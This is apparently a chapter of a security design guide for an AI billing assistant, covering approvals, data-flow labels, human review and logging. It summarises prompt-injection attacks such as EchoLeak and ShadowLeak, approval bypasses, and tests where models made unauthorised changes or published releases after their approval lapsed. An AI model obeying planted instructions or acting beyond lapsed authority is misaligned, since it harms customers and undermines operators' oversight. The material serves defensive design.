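*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls the remedy commit-time authorisation. The system that makes a change permanent must confirm, in the same step, that a complete and current justification exists for that exact change. Suppose the supplier's code puts the €64 refund on hold because the customer changed her bank account last week. A supervisor approves the refund at 10:00, and the assistant issues it at 10:20.

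| What must be true at 10:20 | In this case |
|---|---|
| The approval still exists | The supervisor has not withdrawn it |
| The facts behind it have not changed | The bill and the bank account are the ones she saw |
| Earlier steps are complete | The billing system has issued the corrected bill |
| The request matches the approval | It pays €64, for that bill, to that bank account |
| The route is still open | Nobody has cancelled the task |

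All five must belong to the same approval. Suppose a supervisor approves a refund, and then the meter reading changes. A colleague approves the refund on the new reading but later withdraws that approval. Software that checks separately for an approval still in force and for an approval based on the current reading will find one of each, although no single approval meets both conditions.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published notices of security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent ran, for example because the approval screen left out part of a command. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 notices concern one product, so the collection does not show how common the problem is in others.

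He also tested whether models notice such changes themselves. He instructed five models to act only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. During each task, he withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change.

| Model | No signal | A notice of the change | A tool for looking up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
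| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable has smaller totals because its provider's filters refused some requests. A notice nearly solved the problem for the three strongest models, but authority can change after the last message the model reads. When the receiving service itself checked the authority, no unauthorised change went through. In a separate test with coding tasks, when the service did not check, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published all 12 versions whose approval had lapsed. With the check, they published none, and in 11 cases they used a test site for which they had separate approval.

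If the supplier's payment system has no access to the approval records, the approval service can issue a permit that works once, for that refund only, and expires within seconds. The refund service uses up the permit as it pays. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, his software added less than a millisecond on average to a process of about 50 milliseconds. Badly chosen conditions for approval caused more disruption. Approvals that lapsed after any change in the service blocked nine harmless actions, while approvals that depended only on the relevant facts blocked none. The supplier's approval should therefore lapse when this customer's bill changes, but not when another customer's does.

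The guarantee holds only if the policy lists every relevant fact and every payment passes through the check. The check also cannot undo a disclosure, so information needs a check before it leaves the system.

### Controlling what leaves

An assistant can send data to an outsider through its answer alone, without an email tool. If the answer includes an image from a web address, the application contacts that address when it displays the image, without waiting for a click, and sends any data written into the address. Clicking a link can send data the same way.

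*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw that researchers found while testing Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. Copilot placed emails from outside senders in the same context window as a company's internal files, and the model could follow instructions in those emails. Microsoft had a detector for planted instructions, a filter for outgoing links and a list of sites from which the program could load images, but each had a gap. An outsider could send an employee one email and receive internal information when the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, even if the employee never clicked on anything.

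The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research tool in which the request left from the provider's servers. A company that monitored only its own computers could have missed it, so the check has to run where the requests leave.

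Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from internal data, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting the sites from which a program can load content. A list of approved sites fails if one of them will fetch other addresses on request. The supplier needs only a few routes and can tightly restrict each one.

| Route | Rule in code |
|---|---|
| Email | The code fills in the address on the customer's account, and the model cannot change it |
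| Links in answers | Only pages from a fixed list, with nothing added to the address |
| Images in answers | The application loads none that the model has written |
| Document search | Queries go only to the supplier's own index |
| Attachments | Only the customer's own bills |

An item can be unsafe to send even when its destination is approved. In a second example from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, a user asks an assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with a colleague. One of the three files has an innocuous name but contains guidance on pay that only the personnel department and managers may read. The model shares all three because nothing in its context window mentions the restriction. Code that reads the file's access label can block that file from being shared. Labels on whole files are not enough once the model has combined several sources in one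 answer.

### Tracking where data came from

Data-flow tracking attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the label when a tool is about to use the data. The best-known design for assistants is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. Based on the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor, it would handle the refund like this:

1. A planning model reads only the customer's request and writes a short program that reads the March bill, works out the overcharge, pays it and sends an email.
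2. Ordinary software runs the program one step at a time.
3. If a step involves text from a stranger, such as finding a date in a letter, a second model reads the text. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The software labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, code compares the labels with the supplier's rules. The refund tool accepts an amount only if it came from the billing system, and the email tool rejects text that the recipient may not read.

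Planted text cannot add a step, because the planning model never reads it, but it can still change a value. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* that a false value could reach a correctly chosen tool in CaMeL. The labels are meant to catch this, but they have no effect until someone writes rules that use them. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its rules switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model, compared with none when the rules were on.

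*CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before any of it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents. It found that developers must document exactly what each tool returns, because the planning model writes its program before it reads any results. The supplier could do that quickly for five tools.

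FIDES, another design of this kind, follows labels from source to destination. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that FIDES does not detect influence inside the model's reasoning. For example, a threatening letter might lead a model to choose a larger refund even though no word or number from the letter appears in the request.

Ji and colleagues built a simpler system, SEAgent, on mandatory access control, under which the operator sets the rules and a program cannot loosen them. SEAgent labels tools and data sources instead of single values. It records which sources and agents have passed information to which others during the current request, then checks this record against rules that allow an action, deny it or ask the user. One rule denies any sensitive change after an agent has read unverified outside text. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action, whereas the supplier's refund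 rule refuses it.

### Security, completed tasks and delay

AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted attacks, allows a partial comparison. *SPA* (2026) uses it to test a design that, like CaMeL, plans first, with and without label checks.

| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Trials that the label check stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent of Ji and colleagues | 39.14% | Not measured on AgentDojo | None |
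| SEAgent | 0% | Not measured on AgentDojo | Not measured on AgentDojo |
| *SPA*, plan only | 4 of 949 | 53.0% | None |
| *SPA*, plan and labels | 0 of 949 | 29.0% | About 53% |

Planning before reading stopped most of the attacks in this test. The label check stopped the last four but almost halved the number of completed tasks, usually because it blocked one tool's untrusted output from becoming the input of a more sensitive tool. Legitimate tasks often need this, for example when someone asks an assistant to pay the bill in their inbox. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL, it also completed many fewer tasks with its rules on, but attacks succeeded far more often with them off. The value of the labels therefore depends heavily on the attacks. The paper reports that its own design, RANDORI, blocks nearly all attacks and completes about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, but this result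 still needs independent testing.

SEAgent's 0% doesn't show how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks its rules would have blocked. Ji and colleagues measured wrongful refusals on API-Bank instead, a benchmark without attacks. SEAgent wrongly refused two tasks there, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which SEAgent's labels treated as unverified. Those two were 5.13% of the tasks that needed three or more tools, and SEAgent refused none of the simpler ones. The agent made a higher share of correct tool calls with SEAgent than without it on tasks that needed one tool or at least three, but a lower share on tasks that needed two (71.34% against 79.27%).

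Most of the delay comes from extra model calls. In one test, SEAgent's rule checks took three to six milliseconds. When Ji and colleagues also switched on its memory component, which uses a model to choose what to keep from earlier messages, API-Bank tasks took between 3.1 and 5.8 seconds instead of about 1.9. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences on AgentDojo, because CaMeL writes a program for each task, sometimes more than once, and calls a second model to read untrusted text.

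### Rules that block too much or too little

The *SPA* result strongly supports the objection that fixed rules get in the way of useful work. Suppose 4,000 of the supplier's 100,000 monthly conversations concern refunds. If a rule wrongly held 5% of them, staff would receive 200 cases, which is manageable. If it stopped 53%, they would receive 2,120, and customers might gain little from using the system instead of telephoning.

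Much of this loss comes from letting the model pass untrusted values between tools. In the supplier's design, the code gets the overcharge from the billing system and the bank account from the account system, so a refund contains no value that a stranger wrote. A strict rule about untrusted data would then rarely block a legitimate refund. Holding doubtful requests instead of refusing them also reduces the harm of mistakes. Before enforcing a new rule, the supplier can run it for a month without blocking anything to see which requests it would have stopped.

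Rules also miss harmful actions that look like permitted ones. *Bounded Agents* (2026) found that 14 (78%) of the attacks its checks missed requested the same type of action as the user's task. If the task is to change a scheduled payment, a rule that allows such changes also allows an attacker's change. Labels do not fully solve this. When a user tells an assistant to pay whatever a document says, the document is supposed to determine the payment, and no label shows whether its contents are legitimate. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four separately developed systems failed on nearly the same few cases, and treats those cases as a limit of the whole approach.

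More specific tasks leave less room for such attacks. *AutoDojo* found that attacks succeeded much more often when users named no action and told the agent to follow whatever the content said. The supplier's menu of tasks avoids this, and its limits restrict what an attacker gains from any action that still passes. The limits also restrict a dishonest account holder who sends a false meter reading and asks for the resulting refund. His request satisfies every line of the rule, but he can collect at most €300 in a year, and an accurate reading later will put the money back on his bill.

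## When a person must approve or take over

The supplier's refund rule holds some requests for staff, such as a refund to a bank account that changed in the last 30 days. A staff member either decides whether to allow the one action while the assistant continues the conversation (an approval), or takes over the whole case, and the assistant stops acting on it (a transfer).

### Approving one action or taking over the case

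The assistant should ask a person to approve a request that the supplier's records support if a mistake would have serious consequences. If the facts are in dispute or the decision isn't the assistant's to make, it should hand the case over to a person.

| Criterion | Approve one action | Transfer the case |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | A refund to a newly changed bank account, which the supplier may never get back | A disconnection notice that the customer says is a mistake |
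| Amount | A refund of up to €200 that takes the customer past €300 in 12 months | A refund above €200, which exceeds the assistant's own limit |
| Sensitive data | An email to a landlord that mentions missed payments | A customer who describes an illness or violence at home |
| Doubt about identity | Not suitable | A caller whose PIN does not match |
| Authority | Not suitable | A request for compensation or a special contract |

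A supervisor's approval cannot confirm a user's identity, because the supervisor knows no more than the software about who is typing. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes several failures from a two-week test of AI agents. In one, an outsider changed his display name to the owner's, and the agent gave him administrative access. In another, two agents suspected that a message was fraudulent and checked it by asking the account that might have been compromised. Staff at the supplier should therefore verify identity by calling the phone number already on file, not one given in the chat.

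After a transfer, the staff member works under their own login, and code cancels any approvals still pending in the conversation. The assistant can write a summary so that the customer does not have to start again. Planted text could have influenced it, so the screen should label the summary as unverified and show the bill and the PIN result from the original systems next to it.

### Least agency

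OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025), a list of risks for AI agents, promotes least agency, the principle of giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. Least privilege limits what the agent can access, and least agency also limits what it may do with that access without asking for approval.

The assistant needs access to the refund tool, but the supplier can still choose how much it does alone. It could explain the refund rules, prepare a refund for staff to pay, pay after a person approves, or pay by itself within the limits. The supplier can choose separately for each tool, so it might let the assistant search documents freely and pay small refunds, but never let it start a task that no customer requested. An assistant that only prepares refunds is slower, but a successful prompt injection then produces a bad proposal instead of a payment.

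### What a sound approval contains

Many approval screens show a description that the model wrote. If planted text has influenced the model, the description may misstate the part of the request that the person most needs to check. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) borrows a remedy from digital signatures, where signers should see exactly what they are signing. Software outside the agent reads the actual request and displays it through a channel that the agent cannot write to or answer, then ties the approval to that exact request.

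For the €64 refund to a recently changed bank account, the process would be as follows:

1. The enforcement point saves the complete request and calculates its hash, a short code that changes if any detail of the request changes.
2. Code builds the approval screen from the saved request and the supplier's records, and shows it in the staff system. The assistant tells the customer how long the decision may take.
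3. A supervisor approves or refuses. If the supervisor corrects the amount, the result is a new request, which goes through all the checks again.
4. The approval service records the hash, the supervisor's name and an expiry time.
5. Before paying, the enforcement point compares the hashes, repeats the checks on the bill and the bank account, and uses up the approval. The credential broker then sends the saved request.

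The model does not write the request again after the approval, so it cannot change the amount. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a similar process in which the agent can do other work while waiting and receives the approver's reason for any refusal.

The supervisor needs to see the action, where it came from and what it will do.

| On the screen | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay €64 to the customer's new bank account | Saved request |
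| Who asked | The account holder, logged in, who chose "correct a bill" | Login and task menu |
| Grounds | March bill €212, correct sum €148, nothing refunded yet | Billing system |
| Why it is on hold | The bank account changed six days ago | Account system |
| Effect | The money leaves today and may be hard to recover | Payment records and supplier's rules |
| Assistant's explanation | Shown last and marked as unverified | Model |

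An approval can also state what must stay the same. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a customer cancels the unshipped part of an order. The approval covers the cancelled items, the refund and the new order status, and requires the shipped items to remain unchanged. The supplier's approval could likewise allow one payment and one correction to the March bill, and nothing else on the account.

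Two time limits apply. If nobody answers the request within the first, the software refuses it and tells the customer. The second is how long an approval lasts once given, which can be a few minutes because the software is ready to pay. European rules for online payments already tie each approval to a specific transaction. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the code a payer enters belongs to one amount and one payee, and becomes invalid if either changes.

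The approval also has to be impossible to skip. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that, in the past, the person who approved a program change also made it, using their own login. An agent may hold the necessary credential, so it can make the change while the reviewer is still reading. Only the software that checks the approval should be able to use the credential. At the supplier, the broker therefore accepts refund requests only from the enforcement point.

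The supplier should test that an action cannot change after a person approves it, since its agent software may not prevent this. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent frameworks and could measure this in eight. In four of those, the action could change after approval. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain, a widely used framework, matched approvals to waiting requests by their position in a list. A simple test is to approve a refund to a test account, change the amount by one cent and check that the payment fails.

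Some parts of this design have more evidence than others. Weng's prototype refused all three requests that changed after approval, but it lacked the separate channel, and nobody tested whether people understood the screens. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they saw a screen built from the real request. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. A second device gave no measurable benefit when the screen was trustworthy, so approval in the staff system may be enough for the supplier.

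A customer's confirmation serves a different purpose from a supervisor's approval. When she confirms a change of bank details in her online account, she tells the supplier that she wants the change, but she cannot decide for the supplier whether it owes her a refund. In a coding tool, one person usually makes both kinds of decision.

### The workload

If staff have to approve something in 2% of the supplier's 100,000 monthly conversations, and each decision takes three minutes, they will make 2,000 decisions a month. That takes 100 hours, roughly two thirds of a full-time job.

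This figure depends heavily on the refund amount at which review begins. We assume that half of the 4,000 monthly refund conversations involve more than €50, a quarter more than €100 and a tenth more than €200.

| Staff review refunds above | Decisions a month | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 4,000 | 200 |
| €50 | 2,000 | 100 |
| €100 | 1,000 | 50 |
| €200 | 400 | 20 |

Raising the threshold from €50 to €100 saves 50 hours of review, which would cost €1,500 at €30 an hour. It also leaves 1,000 more refunds unreviewed. If 1% of those were wrong, the supplier would lose at most €1,000, and reviewers would not have caught all of them. The higher threshold is cheaper on these assumptions, as long as the yearly limits stop anyone from collecting many small refunds. Refunds to a newly changed bank account should stay on hold whatever their size, because the change may mean that a thief has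 taken over the customer's account.

### How well people review

People who approve many harmless requests start to approve them out of habit, which is known as approval fatigue. Claude Code originally asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high rate does not prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe.

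In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the tool and was arguing for fewer prompts. The testers were also not risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than usual.

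*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also tested how the screen affects reviewers. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each screen, made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
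| Exact details of the request | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers clearly approved fewer harmful requests when they saw more information. It is less certain that stating the effect helped, because the difference between the last two screens was ten requests out of 120 and could be due to chance. It did not help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where reviewers approved seven of 30 requests with either screen. Reviewers took far less than three minutes, but they had everything on one screen and no customer records to look up.

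Fraud would be much rarer at the supplier than in this study. Suppose 20 of its 2,000 monthly requests are fraudulent. With the best screen's error rates, supervisors would approve about five of them and refuse about 280 legitimate requests, so only one refusal in 20 would be correct. A refusal should therefore lead to a transfer, where the customer can explain, instead of ending the case. If supervisors did only as well as Anthropic's testers, they would approve about 17 of the 20 fraudulent requests.

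The supplier can measure its own rate by occasionally adding fake requests that the code will never pay and counting how many of them supervisors approve. It should also divide the requests among several supervisors. At about 95 requests per working day, one supervisor would exceed 50 before the day ended, while five would have about 19 each.

### Asking less often, grouping and automatic screening

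The simplest way to reduce fatigue is to let some actions through without a prompt, but it is hard to choose which ones. Weng's prototype let through 10.0% of 1,330 known abuses of ordinary programs without a prompt, all using programs on its trusted list. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 everyday commands as impossible to inspect, mostly because their programs were not on the list. A longer list would reduce the share of everyday commands marked this way but let more abuses through. The supplier has an easier task because its refund tool has only a few fixed fields.

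Grouping puts related decisions on one screen. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of individual permission prompts. People seem to examine plans more closely, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous. None of these studies measured how many harmful actions reviewers catch in a group. The supplier could group refunds to the same bank account, since forty payments of €50 look suspicious only when seen together. A list of unrelated refunds with a single "approve all" button would make it easier to miss a bad one.

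An attacker can also wear reviewers down by sending many requests. Kodathala and colleagues recommend merging duplicate requests, limiting how many can wait at once and blocking a requester after repeated refusals. Even with these limits, floods of requests got an approval from a simulated human approver 45% to 60% of the time. The supplier could refuse the task after a few rejected requests instead of letting the assistant try again.

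In automatic screening, software reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a language model that reads the user's messages and the requested actions. It does not see the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions, so neither can persuade it. In the first stage, the model gives a quick yes or no. Only the actions it flags go on to a second, more careful stage. Anthropic published these error rates:

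| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real actions beyond the user's request missed (of 52) | Invented data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If the supplier screened one harmless action in each of its 100,000 conversations and sent every blocked action to staff, the quick stage alone would create 8,500 reviews, or 425 hours of work. Using both stages would reduce this to 400 reviews and 20 hours, but would miss more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

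The screening still did much better than people in the test with 1,053 testers, blocking 89% of the same dangerous commands. The company Apollo Research attacked it with invented cases, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%. Weng cites an independent test that found substantial miss rates, especially when it was unclear what the user had authorised. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

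Ordinary code can also do the screening. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a monitor that tracked where each file came from cut one agent's harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks with the monitor, down from 104 without it. When the monitor received incomplete records, the agent completed 76.7% of harmless tasks.

A coding tool can usually trust its user, but a customer of the supplier may be the thief, and her story could mislead a screening model that reads her messages. The supplier's code should therefore make the first decision, and screening should only add holds to refunds the code would otherwise pay. This makes it less risky for the supplier to raise the review threshold, though it does not shorten the queue. Auto mode also stops and asks a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The supplier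 could transfer a conversation to a person after three refused requests, which would help confused customers and expose persistent attackers.

### Who decides at the supplier

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit for each decision, a second reviewer if the first is unavailable, and a record of who decided and when. The supplier could list these in a short table.

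| Situation | Who decides | What they may see | Time to answer | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of up to €200 on hold | A supervisor | The approval screen and the bill | 4 working hours | Goes to a second supervisor for 4 hours, then the code refuses it |
| Refund above €200 or in dispute | A supervisor, who pays it under their own login | The bills and letters in the dispute | 2 working days | Goes to the head of customer service |
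| Doubt about identity | A call-centre worker | The phone number on file and the PIN result, but no bills yet | 15 minutes in opening hours | The account stays blocked for changes and refunds |
| Daily refund limit of €20,000 reached | The duty manager | The day's totals and a list of refunds without names | 1 hour | Refunds stay on hold |
| Loss of power in a home with medical equipment | The emergency desk, day and night | The address, the supply status and the medical note | 2 minutes | The call goes to the next person on duty until someone answers |

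Refusing by default is safe for refunds because a late payment does little harm, but it would be dangerous in the last row, where doing nothing is the worst outcome. The assistant should also show the emergency number without waiting for the desk to answer.

Nobody should approve their own request. If a call-centre worker uses the assistant to request a refund for a friend's account, someone else has to approve it, and the code can check this by comparing the requester's login with the approver's. The approval screen should open only the records for that request, so that a supervisor who approves 20 refunds a day cannot use it to browse customers' accounts.

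## What to log, who may read it and when to delete it

A customer may complain months after a supervisor refused her refund. To answer her, the supplier needs a record of what she requested, which rule put the request on hold and who made the decision. A full log would also contain her messages, bills and bank details, and every passage the model read. It would duplicate nearly everything the supplier protects elsewhere, and staff who cannot open her account might be able to read it.

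Many organisations record too little. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

### An open log at DeepSeek

In January 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz examined the public internet addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Within minutes it found a database that anyone could query from a web browser without a password. One table contained more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. They included chat histories, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services, all in plain text.

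Wiz told DeepSeek about the exposure, and DeepSeek promptly closed the database. Fortune (2025) also reported the exposure, relying on Wiz's account. Wiz says it ran no intrusive queries. Its account does not establish how many users the entries covered or whether anyone else had copied them.

A password would have kept strangers out. The potential damage was large because one table held working secrets and the text of people's conversations alongside the technical details that engineers need every day. An engineer investigating a slow service needs only the technical details.

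### Event data and content

Event data records who made a request, which tool the assistant used, which rule applied and what the result was. Content is the text of messages, documents, tool results and answers. Event data can settle most questions about a refund, such as whether the code applied the right limit. The supplier needs content for fewer questions, such as whether a customer asked for a change of bank account or a planted sentence prompted it.

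The supplier should keep event records and content in separate stores with different readers and deletion dates. Each event record contains a random reference number that only a few people can use to look up the content.

The content store should save each message once. Each request repeats the conversation so far, so a log of complete requests would have stored the customer's bank account number five times. A list of references to the saved messages is enough to show what the model had read at each step.

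Event data can be sensitive too. A log entry showing that the assistant fetched an account's medical note reveals that the household has one, even if the note itself is stored separately.

### The record of one refund

Suppose the €64 refund went on hold because the customer had recently changed her bank account, and a supervisor approved it. The supplier could record it like this:

| Field | Entry | How the supplier keeps it |
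|---|---|---|
| Time and event number | 10:20:04, event 58213 | In clear |
| Conversation | A random number | In clear |
| Customer | Her account number | Keyed hash |
| Login | Account holder, through the website | In clear |
| Software | The assistant's version and the model's name | In clear |
| Task | "Correct a bill" | In clear |
| Tool and amount | Refund, €64 | In clear |
| Bill | Number of the March bill | Keyed hash |
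| Destination | Bank account number | Keyed hash |
| Rule | Refund rule, version 7: hold, bank account changed within 30 days | In clear |
| Approval | 10:18, the supervisor's staff number | Time in clear, staff number encrypted |
| Approved request | The code that ties the approval to this exact request | Keyed hash |
| Credential | The connector's name, "payments" | In clear |
| Access token for the payment system | None | Dropped |
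| Result | Paid, with the payment system's reference number | In clear |
| What the model had read | References to messages, account fields and refund rules | In clear |
| Messages and tool results | The text, after the software has removed card numbers and passwords | Encrypted, in the content store |
| Name, address and PIN | None | Dropped from the event record |

A keyed hash replaces a number with a code that is always the same for that number, so security staff can see that forty refunds went to one bank account without seeing which account. Encryption hides a value from everyone who lacks the key, but the supplier can recover it, for example to ask the supervisor about the decision. The event record can omit the customer's name because the account system already has it. If the customer complains, software calculates the code for her account number and finds her entries.

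If each conversation in the content store has its own encryption key, the supplier can delete a conversation by destroying its key, which also makes copies in old backups unreadable. This works only if the backups do not contain the keys.

### Why an ordinary hash can be guessed

Someone who steals a log can't turn a hash back into the original text, but they can hash guesses and look for matches. If the supplier's account numbers have eight digits, there are 100 million possible numbers, and a program that calculates 10 million hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds.

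Bank account numbers are longer but partly predictable. In a German IBAN, the country code never changes, the bank's code is public and the check digits can be calculated from the rest. That leaves ten unknown digits for any one bank, or ten billion possibilities. A graphics card that calculates a billion hashes a second would also need ten seconds to try them all.

Some systems add a random value, called a salt, to each number before hashing it. This prevents a thief from using one prepared list against every entry. But the salt is usually stored beside the hash, so the thief can still try all 100 million numbers on a single entry.

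A keyed hash mixes in a long secret key instead:

code = HMAC(key, account number)

HMAC is a standard method for combining a hash function with a key. A thief without the key cannot test guesses at an account number. The key belongs in the secret store, and a small service should calculate the codes so that nobody who reads the log has the key. Someone with the key could still try every account number, so the codes remain personal data. The supplier should also use a different key for each log, so that a reader cannot match a customer in the security log with the same customer in a quality sample.

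The code that ties an approval to a request would have the same weakness if it were an ordinary hash of the whole request. A thief who knew the customer, the bill and the amount could try bank account numbers until the code matched.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

Many applications record their operation in the formats of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define what software should record about a model call. A span is the record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. The ordinary fields include the model's name, token count, conversation ID, tool name and the type of any error.

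Under these conventions, software should not record system instructions, messages or model outputs unless the developer switches this on. The details that a tool receives and the results it returns are also optional. OpenTelemetry describes three ways to proceed:

| Choice | Where OpenTelemetry considers it suitable |
|---|---|
| Record no content | The default |
| Record content in the spans | Systems still in testing, or storage that complies with privacy rules |
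| Keep content in separate storage and record only references | Live systems with sensitive data or a large volume of it |

The separate storage can have its own access rules, as in the supplier's two stores. The conventions also allow an optional hook, code that receives the content of each model call and can change it before the software records anything. The supplier could use it to remove bank numbers. But under the conventions, the hook should run even when the developer hasn't switched on content recording or the software discards the call's span. A team that keeps 1% of its spans could therefore upload every conversation through the hook without noticing.

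OpenTelemetry still gives these conventions the status "Development", and a notice on the older page gives their new location. They are recommendations, so a library may behave differently. The supplier can check by sending an invented bank account number through its test system and searching every log for it.

The fields for model and tool calls do not include the user, the rule that allowed an action or the person who approved it, so the supplier's enforcement point has to log these itself.

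### A test of proportion

Before the supplier logs anything, it should state the purpose, choose the least data that serves it, limit who can read the logs and set a deletion date. "It might be useful one day" is not an adequate purpose because it doesn't help decide how much data to keep or for how long. The retention periods below are choices for this invented company, not legal requirements.

| Purpose | Least data needed | Readers | Deleted after |
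|---|---|---|---|
| Security: find fraud and intrusions | Event data on all conversations | Security team | 12 months |
| Debugging: find and fix faults | Errors and timings, plus redacted content where a conversation failed | Developers who maintain the assistant | 14 days |
| Quality review: check the answers | A redacted random sample of 1% of conversations | Trained reviewers | 60 days |
| Disputes: show what happened and why | Event data on refunds, changes of bank details and complaints | Complaints staff, one case at a time | 3 years |
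| Disputes: show what each side wrote | Content of the same conversations | Complaints staff, one case at a time | 13 months |

Security needs months of data because a patient thief may spread refunds over many accounts. Developers usually look into a fault within days, and if they need longer, they can reproduce it with an invented conversation. The three-year period is based on the assumption that customers in the supplier's country have that long to bring a claim. The supplier deletes content after 13 months, by which time a customer will have received her next annual statement and had a chance to notice an error. When a dispute begins, the supplier keeps that customer's records until the dispute ends.

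Suppose 5,000 conversations a month involve refunds, changes of bank details or complaints, and 2,000 fail with an error. At any time the supplier would hold the content of about 65,000 conversations for disputes, 2,000 for quality review and 1,000 for debugging, a total of 68,000. If it kept everything for 13 months, it would hold 1.3 million, and a thief who broke into the content store would get about 19 times as many.

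If the supplier deletes conversations early, it will be unable to answer some later questions. When a customer complains after six months about a rude reply in an ordinary conversation, only the event data may remain. The supplier could reduce this problem by letting customers download their conversations.

### Where sampling works

A sample works well for quality review. If reviewers find 50 poor answers among 1,000 random conversations, the true rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%, and the supplier would learn little more about what to improve by reading ten times as many.

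Sampling often misses rare events. If 20 of a month's refunds are fraudulent, a log that keeps a random 1% of refunds has only an 18% chance of containing any of them (1 − 0.99²⁰). The supplier should therefore record every refusal, every approval and every action that reads or changes an account, and sample only content and routine measurements such as response times.

Software that decides at the start of a conversation whether to keep its content will discard most conversations that later fail. It can instead hold the content briefly and decide when the conversation ends. Surapani and colleagues similarly suggest keeping a full history for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest.

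### Recording who reads the log

Someone who can read logs can see customers' personal information without opening the account system. Each time a person opens logged content, the software should record who opened it, when, which conversation it was and which case it was for. It should also record searches, because a search for "dialysis" produces a list of ill customers even if the searcher opens nothing.

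According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a small group of approved reviewers must use a controlled route to access the customer conversations the company keeps for safety work. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot suppress or change.

Access records are of little use unless someone reviews them. Each month, someone outside the complaints team can check the conversations staff opened against the list of complaints. If staff opened 60 conversations for 50 complaints, the other ten need an explanation.

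A model that summarises logs should have no tools and no way to send anything out. The content store contains whatever attackers wrote to the assistant, and the same text can manipulate the summarising model.

### Protection against alteration

An intruder who takes over the assistant will want to remove the evidence, and a dishonest employee may too. The application should be able to add entries to the log but not change or delete them, and the model should have no access to it.

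A hash chain makes alteration visible. The code for each entry depends on the entry's text and on the code before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes entry 500, its code changes, and so does the code of every later entry. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, or delete the last hundred entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks correct. To guard against both, the software sends the newest code and the number of entries to a separate system every few minutes, preferably one with different administrators.

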